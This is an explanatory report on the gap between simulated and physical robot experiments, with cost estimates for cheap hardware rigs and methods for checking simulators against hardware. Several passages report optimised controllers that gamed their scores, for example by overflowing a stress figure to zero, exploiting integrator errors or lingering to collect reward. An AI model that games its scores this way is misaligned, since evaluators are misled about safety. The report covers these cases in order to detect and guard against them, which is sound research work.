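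The robot then climbed two 6 cm steps in 8 of 10 trials, without retraining. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the trials show that the policy can work on hardware but give little information about how reliable it is. Most of the failures in these and later trials came from contact. One wheel caught on a step while the other kept moving, the robot leaned against a step with its wheels slipping, or its body jammed against the next step before it had straightened up. Better propeller measurements alone wouldn't have been enough to predict any of these failures.

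### Why optimisation makes the gap worse

Simulator errors cause more problems when an experiment uses an optimiser, such as reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm. An engineer who writes a controller by hand will run into a rare simulator error only by bad luck, but an optimiser tries a huge number of behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, including those that score well because of the error.

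Suppose one behaviour in a thousand triggers a simulator bug that greatly increases the score. A single controller chosen without regard to the score has a 0.1% chance of triggering it. If an optimiser tries 10,000 independent behaviours, the chance that at least one triggers it is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. The optimiser then builds on that behaviour. A small sim-to-real gap for a hand-written controller is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be small for a policy trained in the same simulator.

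### Circuits that used the room around them

Running the optimiser on hardware avoids simulator errors, but it creates a different problem. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose logic gates users can reconnect by loading new bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 cells of the chip and no clock. The task is hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 ms and 0.1 ms.

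The algorithm tested 50 circuits per generation on the real chip, for 5,000 generations. Each test took about five seconds and gave a higher score for a larger difference in average output voltage between the two tones. The final circuit, in which only 32 cells affected performance, did the task perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Yet when Thompson fixed their values, the circuit performed worse, and in one case almost stopped working. He suggests that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. In an ordinary logic simulator, which treats each gate as on or off and each wire as separate, fixing these cells would have had no effect on the output.

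The circuit worked across the 10 °C range it was exposed to during the experiment, but made mistakes when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded it onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit couldn't depend on the quirks of a single chip.

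*The evolved radio and its implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors. Early attempts that rewarded only oscillation failed, so he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. Ten of the twenty runs then produced real oscillators at the target frequency of 25 kHz.

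Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They acted as radios, though nobody had designed them to, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which they then amplified. The signals were steady enough during the 2 ms test to earn a good score. A simulation would have reproduced this behaviour only if somebody had thought to include the computers' radio emissions.

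The real oscillators also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. The circuits didn't oscillate in simulation, even when the researchers included all the stray capacitance they expected. Bird and Layzell conclude that simulating the evolution of new sensors is practically impossible, because a programmer has to decide in advance what the circuit can sense.

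That conclusion is convincing for discovering an unexpected effect, but much less so for studying it afterwards. In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits had stopped working whenever he unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because it gave them a path to ground. Once he knew this, he added a resistor to the simulation to represent the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked.

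### Bugs that hardware would not allow

Evolutionary algorithms have long found faults in simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers, going back to the 1990s. In one, Karl Sims was evolving virtual creatures to swim, and some learned to propel themselves at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly.

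The cause was the simulator's use of the Euler method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each time step. For a part that vibrates like a weight on a spring, this multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is the vibration rate in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step in seconds. With ωΔt = 0.01, the energy rises by about 1% over 100 steps, which is too little to notice. With a vibration ten times as fast, it rises by about 170% over the same number of steps. The method was accurate enough for ordinary swimming, but the creatures evolved towards movements that it simulated inaccurately.

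Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment is closer to a safety test. He used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a ship, and controllers scored better if they put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Almost at once, the algorithm produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. They commanded forces so large that the number overflowed in the computer's memory and became zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. Anyone who treated the score as evidence of safety would have approved a controller that could have destroyed a real aircraft.

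Other stories in the collection involve flawed rewards rather than bugs. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, some evolved into tall towers that fell over. A real tower would also gain speed by falling, so the simulator got the physics right.

A recent example of this sort comes from DoubleBee. The robot could earn about 9 points per time step just by staying upright and using its propellers well, but reaching the goal ended the run and so ended this reward. With 500 steps left, lingering near the goal would have earned about 4,500 points, ignoring discounting, compared with 1,000 for finishing. Li, Bhimwal and colleagues therefore added a bonus for the time remaining. They also found that judging success only by distance from the goal inflated the success rate by up to 6.3 times, mostly by counting robots that had fallen over. Both problems were visible in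 simulation, and building a robot would not have removed either.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. The cases in this section differ in what went wrong and in whether the trick would still work on hardware.

| Case | Source of the high score | Would it work on hardware? | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling towers | Speed from falling over | Yes | The reward |
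| Lingering stair-climber | Points for every step before the goal | Yes | The reward |
| Twitching swimmers | Energy from calculation errors | No | The simulator |
| Aircraft brake | A force too large for the computer to store | No | The simulator |
| Evolved radio | Signals from nearby computers | Only near a similar source | The reward, which accepted amplified noise |
| Tone-detecting circuit | Doing the task, with help from stray effects in the chip | Yes, on similar silicon at similar temperatures | The narrow test conditions |

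Thompson's circuit isn't reward hacking, because it did what he asked. It is better evidence about robustness, since a system can pass every test by relying on something nobody recorded and then fail when that changes. The radio is an example of reward hacking on hardware. Moving an experiment from a simulator to a rig therefore removes the simulator's bugs but not the mistakes in the reward, and it also lets the optimiser exploit physical effects in the rig and its surroundings.

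A rig is a good way to confirm that a suspected trick depends on a simulator bug, but researchers often don't need one to find the bug. The researchers in these stories noticed the bugs by watching the simulation or by distrusting a score that was too good. However, the stories include only the tricks that somebody noticed, and researchers could have missed others. A policy that gained 5% from a small contact error, for example, might look normal.

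Some software checks can catch the less obvious cases. The team can rerun the trained policy with the time step cut in half, since a real physical effect should barely change while a calculation error usually shrinks. It can compare the energy the robot gains with the work done by its simulated motors. It can also run the policy in a second simulator with different contact rules. If the policy's advantage disappears in any of these tests, the team has found a problem without buying hardware. If the advantage persists in all of them, a short physical trial of that one behaviour is more useful than a long trial of the whole task.

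### Limiting what reaches the motor

One way to guard against a policy exploiting an undiscovered error is to limit what any policy can make the motors do. Keith Gariepy, an engineer, proposes this on Manifund, where he is seeking money to develop *Sentinel*, a small circuit board that sits between the controller and the actuator. The board checks each command against fixed limits on velocity, acceleration, position and effort (the force or torque that the motor applies). In its normal mode, it replaces a command that exceeds a limit with the nearest permitted one and logs the change.

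Velocity and effort limits protect against different harms. A moving part's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy it carries into a collision to a quarter. Once the part is in contact, effort matters more. With a 2 N·m limit on a joint, the motor can push with up to about 5 N at the end of a 40 cm arm. Neither limit would stop a robot from slowly pouring boiling water onto somebody. Gariepy does not claim that the device makes robots safe around people, and says that safety also depends on the payload, the tool and the workspace.

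He puts more weight on making the tests repeatable than on the board. His plan includes a written specification of the limits and stopping behaviour, a set of tests that anyone can run, and "evidence packs" with the settings, software version, logs and response times from each run. Some tests would send malformed messages to check that bad data can't lock up the board. In *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible*, a forum post about the plan, he asks whether this layer matters much compared with errors in perception or planning, and whether unnecessary stops would tempt people to bypass it.

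So far there is little evidence that it works. The bench demonstration shows only that an actuator moves freely between set angles, such as 10 and 170 degrees, and that the board changes any command that would take it further. This tests the position limit but not the velocity or effort limits. Gariepy has published a draft of the specification and a sample evidence pack, but reproduction by other laboratories is still a goal. *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, also a developer's account of their own project, describes a similar system that checks each proposed action against limits declared by the robot's builder and adds a separate layer that responds only to the robot's measured state.

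A log of commands can't show whether the actuator moved as commanded. If gravity pulls a heavy arm down faster than the velocity limit, the board could record a permitted command while the arm exceeds the limit. The same could happen after a collision or with a worn gear. The plan includes a separate sensor to measure the actual movement, but only at a later stage. That measurement needs hardware most, because a team can test the message handling with the board alone.

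When Gariepy presented *Proposal: Reproducible actuator-boundary safety* on a forum for robot developers, one commenter listed what would make the tests credible. The tests should include attempts to reach the motor without going through the board, and there should be a description of what each component does when it fails. The tests should also be run with the protection switched off to confirm that they then fail, since otherwise they aren't measuring the protection. They should cover high command rates, because a limit that holds at 10 commands a second may not hold at 200. The results should also include the rate of violations when the system isn't under stress.

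A cheap rig could run most of these tests. One servo, a weighted lever and a separate angle sensor would be enough to check whether the lever stays within its velocity limit when the load pulls in the direction of motion, and whether it holds its position after a stop. If the rig passed, researchers would still have to repeat the loaded tests on the target system's own actuators.

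## Choosing a rig and counting its cost

A single servo on a bench is enough to study one motor, but studying a whole machine requires a complete rig. Several teams have published designs for rigs that cost less than 5,000 dollars to build. Few of these rigs were designed for safety experiments. Most were built to study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, so they can survive a lot of clumsy movement.

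### What a team can build or buy

*RealAnt* (Boney, Sainio and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-legged robot based on "Ant", a simulated creature that researchers have long used to compare learning algorithms. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier robot based on the same model. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a robot that plays a tabletop game in which two players move magnets under a board to push strikers at a ball. *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presents a three-fingered hand called D'Claw and a four-legged robot called D'Kitty. Of the four, ROBEL comes closest to a safety rig, because its software counts how often a robot exceeds its limits on joint angle, speed and motor current.

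The SO-101 is a small desktop arm from the AI company Hugging Face and its partner RobotStudio. Hugging Face's assembly guide, *SO-101*, covers a pair of arms, a leader that a person moves and a follower that copies it. The table also includes the causal chambers, the light and wind tunnels from the discussion of sensing. MuJoCo and PyBullet are physics simulators, like Isaac Lab.

| Rig | Price | What it measures | Assembly | Reset between trials | Repair | Matching simulator |
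|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealAnt (2020) | €354, plus €251 for tracking | Joint angles and speeds, and body position from a webcam | Under 1 hour with soldering, after 13.5 hours of 3D printing | By hand | Reprint broken parts | MuJoCo and PyBullet |
| Open Ant (2026) | About $2,200, or $500 for the Lite version | Joint angles and speeds, body rotation and acceleration, and position from a webcam | 2 to 5 hours, no soldering | Rarely needed, except when cables tangle | Reprint broken parts | MuJoCo |
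| KlaskTron (2026) | Under $2,500 | Positions and speeds of the ball and both strikers | About 20 hours | Automatic | Standard and printed parts | Isaac Lab |
| ROBEL (2019) | $3,500 for the hand, $4,200 for the quadruped | Joint angles and speeds, motor current and temperature | 4 hours for the hand, 6 for the quadruped | Automatic for the hand | Swap standard modules | MuJoCo |
| SO-101 arm | From $130, or about $377 for a pair in kit form | Joint angles, with cameras extra | From a step-by-step guide | A person usually puts the objects back | Standard motors and printed parts | Simulated environments in its software library |
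| Causal chambers (2024) | Recordings are free | Light, images, air pressure, sound and electric current | From published blueprints | Automatic | Published parts list | Physical models of varying detail |

The lowest SO-101 price is the company's own figure, reported in *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101, an Upgraded Low-Cost 3D-Printable Autonomous Robot Arm*, and probably covers one arm whose owner prints the parts. The price for a pair is the sum of two RCDrone listings: $312 for motors, boards and cables in *SO-ARM101 Robot Arm Servo Motor Kit Pro for LeRobot*, and $65 for the plastic parts in *SO-ARM101 Low-Cost AI Arm 3D Printed Skeleton*.

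RealAnt's price is six years old, and 90% of it is for the eight servos. The Open Ant Lite gives a rough idea of what a similar robot costs now, because it uses eight servos of the model that Boney and colleagues suggest as a newer alternative. ROBEL's prices are older still, so it is more useful as a design to learn from than as a guide to current costs.

The SO-101 is probably the easiest of these rigs to buy. The makers of XLeRobot, a wheeled robot that carries two SO-101 arms, say one supplier has sold more than 5,000 of the arms. Two-legged robots have also come within this price range. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) puts the parts for one at about $2,500 and includes tools for measuring how its motors behave.

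A headline price often leaves out equipment that the experiment needs. RealAnt needs a camera and printed markers to track its position, which bring the total to €605. That total still excludes the power supply, the 3D printer and the two computers that Boney and colleagues used.

### How newcomers and repairs fared

The best evidence on how quickly beginners can use a rig comes from a winter school in Malaysia, where five teams totalling 20 people had three days with the Open Ant. They had limited experience of robotics and reinforcement learning, and none had used this robot. According to Lupu and colleagues, every team got a robot to learn on the hardware and transferred a policy from the simulator.

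The teams had help that a lone researcher would lack. Students at a local university had already built the robots, and the teams started from learning programs that worked. Without a guide, the students needed four to six hours to build a robot, much of it spent undoing mistakes. Once they understood the design, they needed less than two hours. Lupu and colleagues had also designed their learning tasks to give a positive result within an hour. So a newcomer can probably repeat a known experiment within days, but a new safety experiment would take longer because nobody has debugged it yet.

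Some repairs were quick. When a leg broke during one of five 80-minute learning trials, the team fixed it within ten minutes and continued. They noticed a missing screw, which may have put extra load on the leg.

An electrical fault took more work. During long runs, the computer kept briefly losing contact with the motors. According to the supplement to *The Open Ant*, the team used an oscilloscope and found that every dropout coincided with a dip in the supply voltage. Vibration was probably loosening the power plug, and the dips stopped when the team wired the supply straight to the board. The arm that preceded the SO-101 had a similar weakness. CNX Software's *SO-ARM101 open-source dual robotic arm kit works with Hugging Face’s LeRobot* (2025) says that the SO-101's new wiring prevents disconnections at the third joint.

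A loose connector can do more damage to a safety experiment than a broken robot leg, because the broken leg is easy to see. If the connector makes a motor fail to respond to commands for a tenth of a second, the fault looks much like a late reaction by the controller, and the team could easily record it as one.

Reliability claims also depend on how long the rig ran. Ramachandran and colleagues report more than 30 consecutive games on KlaskTron without a hardware failure. The ten games they describe in detail averaged about 31 seconds, so if the others were similar, 30 games would amount to about 16 minutes of play. In the blog post *ROBEL*, Ahn and Kumar (2019) put ROBEL's total use at over 14,000 hours.

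### Costs missing from the parts list

Supervision is often the largest of these costs. RealAnt learned each task from ten minutes of data, recorded in 60 ten-second episodes. But each cycle, including the training after the episode, took about 110 seconds, so collecting the data took 1 hour and 50 minutes. Someone had to stay nearby for much of that time to put the robot back at its starting point.

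A well-chosen task can reduce this work. The Open Ant walks back and forth across a small circle, and the software reverses the rewarded direction whenever the robot crosses the edge, so nobody has to carry it back to the middle. Its cables still tangled occasionally, and someone had to pause the run to free it. KlaskTron resets itself, but it takes about 20 hours to build.

Calibration also takes time, though the equipment can be simple. To set the stiffness of the simulated joints, the Open Ant team stood one leg on a kitchen scale, bent it in small steps and recorded the force. They measured friction by tilting a plate of the floor material with the robot on it. They then had to adjust the simulated contacts because a policy had learned to slide forwards in the simulator by jittering its feet. Ramachandran and colleagues recorded KlaskTron's motors to train a small network that imitates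 them. The paper gives the recording's length as 12.5 minutes in one place and 23.2 in another, but either is short compared with the time it takes to write the software around it.

A calibration can also go out of date. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet, and its steps raised fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction. A team that runs a rig for weeks should therefore repeat a few of its original measurements at the end.

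### The cost of one usable trial

Suppose a team wants to know whether a monitor stops a small robot arm before it enters a forbidden area. As with the printed decals, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 trials, so the team plans 300 usable ones. The costs below are assumptions, with labour at $40 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Two arms, a camera, clamps and spares | $600 |
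| Assembly | 20 hours up to the first working run | $800 |
| Calibration | 10 hours | $400 |
| Space | One bench for the project | $100 |
| Running the trials | 3 minutes of attendance per attempt, with one attempt in ten unusable | $667 |
| Breakage | One repair, with $50 of parts and 4 hours of work | $210 |
| Total | | $2,777 |

In general,

cost per usable trial = F/n + a/u + r

The cost per usable trial is F/n + a/u + r, where F is the fixed cost of getting the rig ready, n is the number of usable trials, a is the cost of one attempt, u is the share of attempts that give usable data, and r is the cost of repairs per usable trial. Here that is 1,900/300 + 2/0.9 + 0.70, or about $9.26. If the team had counted only the parts, it would have got $2.

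If the software is free, building the scene and connecting the monitor takes 30 hours, and each run uses a cent of computing, the 300 simulated trials cost $1,203, or about $4 each. That total excludes checking that the simulated arm moves like a real one. For that, the team needs a real arm, so it pays the $1,900 to get the rig ready. It then runs 50 of the trials both in simulation and on the real arm, with the physical runs costing $146, and spends another 10 hours comparing the results and correcting the model.

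| Method | Cost per trial, 300 trials | Cost per trial, 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Rig | $9.26 | $3.56 |
| Simulator without validation | $4.01 | $0.41 |
| Simulator validated on the rig | $12.16 | $1.23 |

With these figures, the validated simulator becomes cheaper than the rig at about 600 trials. For fewer trials, a team that insists on validation may as well run the whole experiment on the rig. For more, the rig is more useful for checking the simulator than for running trials.

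The answer depends on wages. At $100 an hour, a trial on the rig would cost about $19, but it would cost less than $3 for a student who counts their own time as free. A team that can use someone else's simulator avoids most of the cost in the last row, provided that the simulator has been validated for the behaviour the team wants to study. KlaskTron's simulator runs 20 million steps in about 12 minutes on one graphics card. At 50 steps a second, the physical robot would need more than four and a half days of play to complete as many.

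The formula also shows how much money automatic resets save. If they cut staff time from three minutes to 18 seconds per attempt, they save $2 per usable trial. That is $600 over 300 trials, which may not cover the cost of building the mechanism, and $6,000 over 3,000 trials, which probably would.

### Who gains from cheap hardware

Cheap rigs help most when a group has time and skill but little money. The Malaysian students built five Open Ants, which would have cost about $11,000 even at the full price of $2,200 each. Low prices also make it easier to check other people's results, because few groups could repeat an experiment that needed an industrial robot. Ahn and Kumar report that two laboratories rebuilt the ROBEL robots from the documentation alone, and that D'Claw hands at the two sites learned a task at a similar rate and reached the same final performance.

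The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new organisation, wants more people to study the safety of general-purpose robots that run on large AI models. Its founders make a stronger claim about access, arguing that the field has too few people with the right mix of skills and that the need for hardware worsens the shortage. They say that someone who studies language models can often start with paid access to a model and one consumer graphics card. Robot research usually needs a physical robot, a simulator and enough computing power to train policies, and they say few university groups have all three.

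The institute plans a 12-week fellowship that would provide a stipend, mentors, robots and computing. It also plans two workshops a year alongside robotics conferences, and a free online course from 2027. It has chosen not to run its own research team, because its founders think training people will have a larger effect.

The price of hardware doesn't look like the main obstacle. Twelve weeks of full-time work at $40 an hour is worth $19,200. An Open Ant costs about 11% of that, and a pair of SO-101 arms about 2%. Thousands of SO-101 arms are already in use, but this is weak evidence because most buyers probably have no interest in safety research.

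The founders' claim is more convincing for the robots they care about most. A $130 arm can't lift much and isn't very dexterous, and training large policies takes far more computing than running them. A student with an SO-101 could study delayed stop commands or misleading camera images, but not how a household robot behaves over a long day of varied chores.

Time and know-how may be scarcer than robots. Lupu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning researchers often avoid robots because of past difficulties, especially the long wait for a first success and the trouble of repairs. By the time a robot works, the researcher may be about to leave the laboratory. The winter school fits this explanation, because beginners needed only three days once others had built the robots and supplied working code. If time and know-how are the scarcer resources, the most useful part of the fellowship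 may be the people who keep its robots running. The founders also plan to use simulators for their course exercises, so they seem to expect beginners can learn a good deal without a robot.

### Shared recordings and remote rigs

Researchers can answer some questions with shared data, such as the causal chambers' recordings, without buying hardware. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software library, includes recorded demonstrations, trained models and simulated environments that people can use before they own a robot arm, according to Waveshare, which sells SO-101 kits.

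A recording cannot respond to a system's actions, and it covers only the conditions someone chose to record. Gamella and colleagues can configure their chambers in a huge number of ways, but their first collection of data covers four of them.

A remote laboratory would let a team choose its own actions without owning the rig. The chambers suit remote use because the user writes a list of instructions and the onboard computer carries them out without supervision. Sharing also spreads the fixed cost. If ten teams each ran 300 trials on the arm in the worked example, the cost per trial would fall from $9.26 to $3.56, plus the cost of running the booking system.

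When working remotely, the team can't unplug a sensor, add weight to the arm or look for a loose wire. If its controller runs at home, the internet connection adds a delay that the target system wouldn't have, so the controller should run on a computer beside the rig. Someone also has to be on site to put back dropped objects and make repairs, which is why the chambers are easier to share than an arm.

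### Paying for resemblance

A cheaper rig usually resembles the target system less, and much of the difference is in the motors. The SO-101 costs about $22 per joint, the Open Ant Lite $63, the standard Open Ant $275 and ROBEL's quadruped $350. More expensive motors tend to have metal gears, more torque and better protection against overheating.

The Lite version of the Open Ant saves money, but its motors can overheat in long experiments. According to the supplement, its knees need an estimated 0.54 N·m while the robot stands on two legs, nearly twice the 0.28 N·m its motors are rated for in continuous use. When the team stalled the joints under a heavy load, one Lite knee motor reached its 72 °C limit after about half an hour and shut down, while the standard version's motors kept running for the full hour. A Lite robot might therefore overheat and stop during a long test of a shutdown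 mechanism, and that stop would not be evidence about the mechanism.

Ramachandran and colleagues first tried cheaper stepper motors in KlaskTron, but these stalled and slipped during fast play, so the team switched to brushless motors. The extra cost made sense because the rig was built to study fast contact. A rig for testing whether a stop command gets past a blocked message queue could have used almost any motor.

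A team should therefore spend its money on whichever part its claim depends on. If the claim depends on the target system's camera, the team can mount that camera on a $130 arm. If it depends on message handling, the target system's own computer and radio matter far more than the arm. Contact force is harder to study cheaply because it depends on the motor, the gears, the arm's weight and the surface together.

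### Research, teaching and demonstration

A teaching rig should work nearly every time and give students a result before the class ends. Boney and colleagues suggest using RealAnt to introduce programming, 3D printing, motor control and machine learning, and they think a robot that teaches itself to walk could make students curious. That is a good reason to buy one for teaching, but a researcher needs an experiment whose result might change somebody's mind.

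The same rig can serve for both demonstration and research. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 walking policies in their simulator, picked ten with a range of scores and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, which makes a good demonstration. Their ranking changed, which is more useful for research, and the best policy in the simulator came sixth on the robot. But some of the weaker policies tangled the cable much more often, so the cable may have caused part of the change.

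After learning on vinyl, RealAnt walked about 28% more slowly on a hardwood floor and about 9% faster on a rug. A researcher can repeat this inexpensive test in an afternoon to check whether the friction in a simulator is about right.

KlaskTron lost nine of ten games to a recreational player, often missing the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 cm, so it makes a poor demonstration if the audience wants to see the robot win. Ramachandran and colleagues traced part of the error to the magnets, which let the striker lag about 0.4 cm behind the carriage under the board whenever it changes direction. A researcher can measure that lag, add it to the simulator and find out how many misses it explains.

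## Comparing simulated and physical runs of one experiment

A team that has both a simulator and a rig can run the same experiment on each and compare the results. The comparison is useful only if the team starts and scores both runs in the same way. If the simulated arm starts with its gripper open and the real arm with its gripper closed, a difference in the results may come from the gripper's starting position rather than from physics.

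### Planning the runs

Suppose a team is testing a monitor that should stop a small robot arm before it enters a forbidden area. The team first writes down the claim and the measure. The distance left between the arm and the boundary is more informative than whether the arm stayed out, because an arm that stops 2 mm short is much closer to failing than one that stops 40 mm short.

The team then pairs every physical run with a simulated run that has the same starting position, speed, target and object. If the policy uses random numbers, both runs should use the same seed, the number that fixes the random sequence. Even so, paired runs often end differently, because a tiny shift in an object's position can decide whether a grasp succeeds. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (SureSim) addresses this by running the simulation from 20 points within a 2 cm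 square for each real start and averaging the scores.

Repeating some physical runs from the same start also helps. If two real runs differ by 5 mm, a 5 mm difference between a real run and a simulated one is little evidence against the simulator.

Before using the rig, the team should write down what it expects. Suppose the policy succeeds in 85% of simulated runs. If the real success rate is also 85%, then 40 real runs will give between 29 and 38 successes about 98% of the time. A result of 25 would count against the simulator, but 31 would not. Without a written prediction, the team could easily decide afterwards that 25 was close enough.

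The order of the physical runs should be random. Suppose a rig's success rate falls steadily from 90% to 70% over 40 runs because a gear is wearing out. If the team tests one controller in the first 20 runs and an identical copy in the last 20, it should expect success rates of about 85% and 75%, a ten-point difference due only to wear. Running the two copies in pairs, with a coin toss to decide which goes first in each pair, removes this bias.

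The log should let somebody else repeat any run and work out why it failed. It needs the software version, settings, seeds, starting positions, and timed commands and sensor readings. Battery voltage, motor temperature, aborted runs and the name of whoever reset the rig are also worth recording. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a rig costing under $1,000 on which a small robot plays video games by moving a joystick. The rig's software saves the settings and seeds with every result, and its camera has fixed focus and exposure so that neither can change between runs.

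### Adding one physical part at a time

If the results differ, the team still has to find out which channel is responsible. It can do this by running the experiment on a series of set-ups between the simulator and the full rig, each with one more physical part than the last.

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a series like this around Breakout, a video game in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The parts cost less than 400 dollars, excluding computers. The game stays the same throughout the series, but the agent (the learning program that plays it) gradually loses direct access to it.

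In the simulation, the agent receives the picture straight from the game, and the game waits for each action. In the camera set-up, the agent watches the screen through a camera, but the game still waits. In the full set-up, the game runs on a separate computer at 60 frames a second without waiting for the agent, which plays through a circuit board that imitates a keyboard.

The team trained one agent in each set-up for 10 million steps. It scored them with

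human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

so 0 is random play and 1 is the level of an average human. The table gives the average of the middle half of 100 test games, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Set-up | Agent trained in simulation | Agent trained in the same set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.61 (11.32 to 12.01) | The same agent |
| Camera, game waits | 0.006 (−0.007 to 0.024) | 0.65 (0.60 to 0.70) |
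| Camera and keyboard, game doesn't wait | 0.021 (0.013 to 0.028) | 0.49 (0.45 to 0.53) |

The simulation-trained agent fell from far above human level to almost random play. Zhou and colleagues put the gap at 11.6, or 1,160% of human-level performance. The figure exceeds 100% because it is relative to human performance, and the agent started at more than eleven times that level.

The camera alone was enough to cause this failure, even though its slightly blurred, distorted and dark pictures would hardly bother a person. Because the agent was already playing almost at random, the keyboard and the running game could hardly make it play worse, so its scores don't show whether timing mattered.

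The agents trained on the hardware are more useful for that question. Scores were about a quarter lower in the full set-up than with the camera alone. However, the full set-up added a keyboard that holds each key down for 116 ms, or about seven frames, and the game also no longer waited for the agent. Either change could have caused the drop. Each set-up also had only one agent, so the confidence intervals cover variation between games but not between training runs.

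Another test could separate these effects without any hardware. The team could run the game without waiting for the agent to act, while still giving it a perfect picture. If the simulation-trained agent also failed under these conditions, timing would be a problem by itself.

Some of the fragility would probably also have shown up in software. When the team shifted the cropped camera image up by five pixels, the scores of both hardware-trained agents fell to about 0.02. A researcher could make the same shift in simulation in a few minutes. The simulation-trained agent may have failed largely because the camera image didn't line up exactly with the one it had learned from, although the paper reports no test of this.

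The order in which a team adds parts can affect what it blames for a failure. Suppose a policy copes with camera blur alone and with delay alone but fails with both. A team that adds the camera first will see the failure when it adds the delay and blame timing, while a team that adds the delay first will blame sensing. Testing all four combinations (neither, blur only, delay only and both) would show that the failure requires both.

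A safety experiment would also need a different score, because averaging the middle half of the games discards the worst quarter. That is reasonable for measuring skill but could leave out every dangerous run.

The platform has no moving parts, so it covers sensing and timing but not physical contact. Zhou and colleagues first tried a mechanical finger that pressed real keys, but it was noisy and they would have needed one for each key. The joystick robot in *Physical Atari* could be a further stage. Javed and colleagues showed a marker on the screen and found that the robot took about 165 ms to move the joystick in response, not counting the time a neural network would need to choose an action.

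*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) uses a looser series of stages to test software that plans a robot's tasks. The same planner runs first in video games that need no motor control, then in simulated physics, and finally on real robots. This is a cheap way to catch planning mistakes, but the tasks change along with the physics, so a lower score on a real robot would not show how much of the drop came from hardware.

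### Whether a simulator ranks policies correctly

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know which of several policies is best. SIMPLER, from the earlier robot-arm example, is meant for this. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built simulated copies of two common robot set-ups and used them to test policies trained on real robot data. They wanted policies that do better on the robot to also do better in the simulator, and did not try to make the copies exact.

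To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until the gripper followed the recorded path. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Over about 1,500 simulated and real runs, success rates in simulation correlated strongly with those on the real arm.

Researchers use three measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's simulated and real ranks and N is the number of policies. Both correlations are 1 for perfect agreement.

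Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced the third measure, the mean maximum rank violation or MMRV, because a mistake matters more when the policies are far apart. For two policies i and j with real success rates R_i and R_j,

V(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = the average over i of the largest V(i, j)

An MMRV of 0 means the simulator ranked every pair of policies correctly. The example below compares two simulators using hypothetical success rates for four policies.

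| | Robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Policy B | 75% | 65% | 30% |
| Policy C | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Policy D | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MMRV | | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbours in the ranking, so both have the same Spearman correlation. Simulator X swaps A and B, which differ by only five points on the robot. Simulator Y swaps B and C, which differ by 35 points, so its MMRV is seven times that of X. The Pearson correlation also distinguishes the simulators here, but it can be unstable when all the policies have similar real success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore reports all three measures, while *SimFoundry* (2026) reports the Pearson correlation and MMRV.

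Later tests of SIMPLER have been less encouraging. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for testing policies on real robots with little human help, found that SIMPLER's results sometimes matched the real ones well and sometimes didn't. One policy did very badly at putting a toy eggplant in a simulated sink but usually succeeded on the real robot. The gap between simulation and reality affects some policies more than others, so a simulator may rank them incorrectly. If it lowered every policy's score by ten points, the ranking would still be correct.

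Small comparisons can also make a simulator look better than it is. Four policies can be ranked in 24 orders, four of which have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 with the physical ranking, so a simulator that ranked the policies at random would do that well one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, so it calculates correlations over all 16 combinations of method and task. This makes the figure more stable, but if every method does well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones, both in the simulator and on the robot, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulator's ranking within each task is random. *H2RBench* also calculates MMRV within each task, which helps to reveal this problem.

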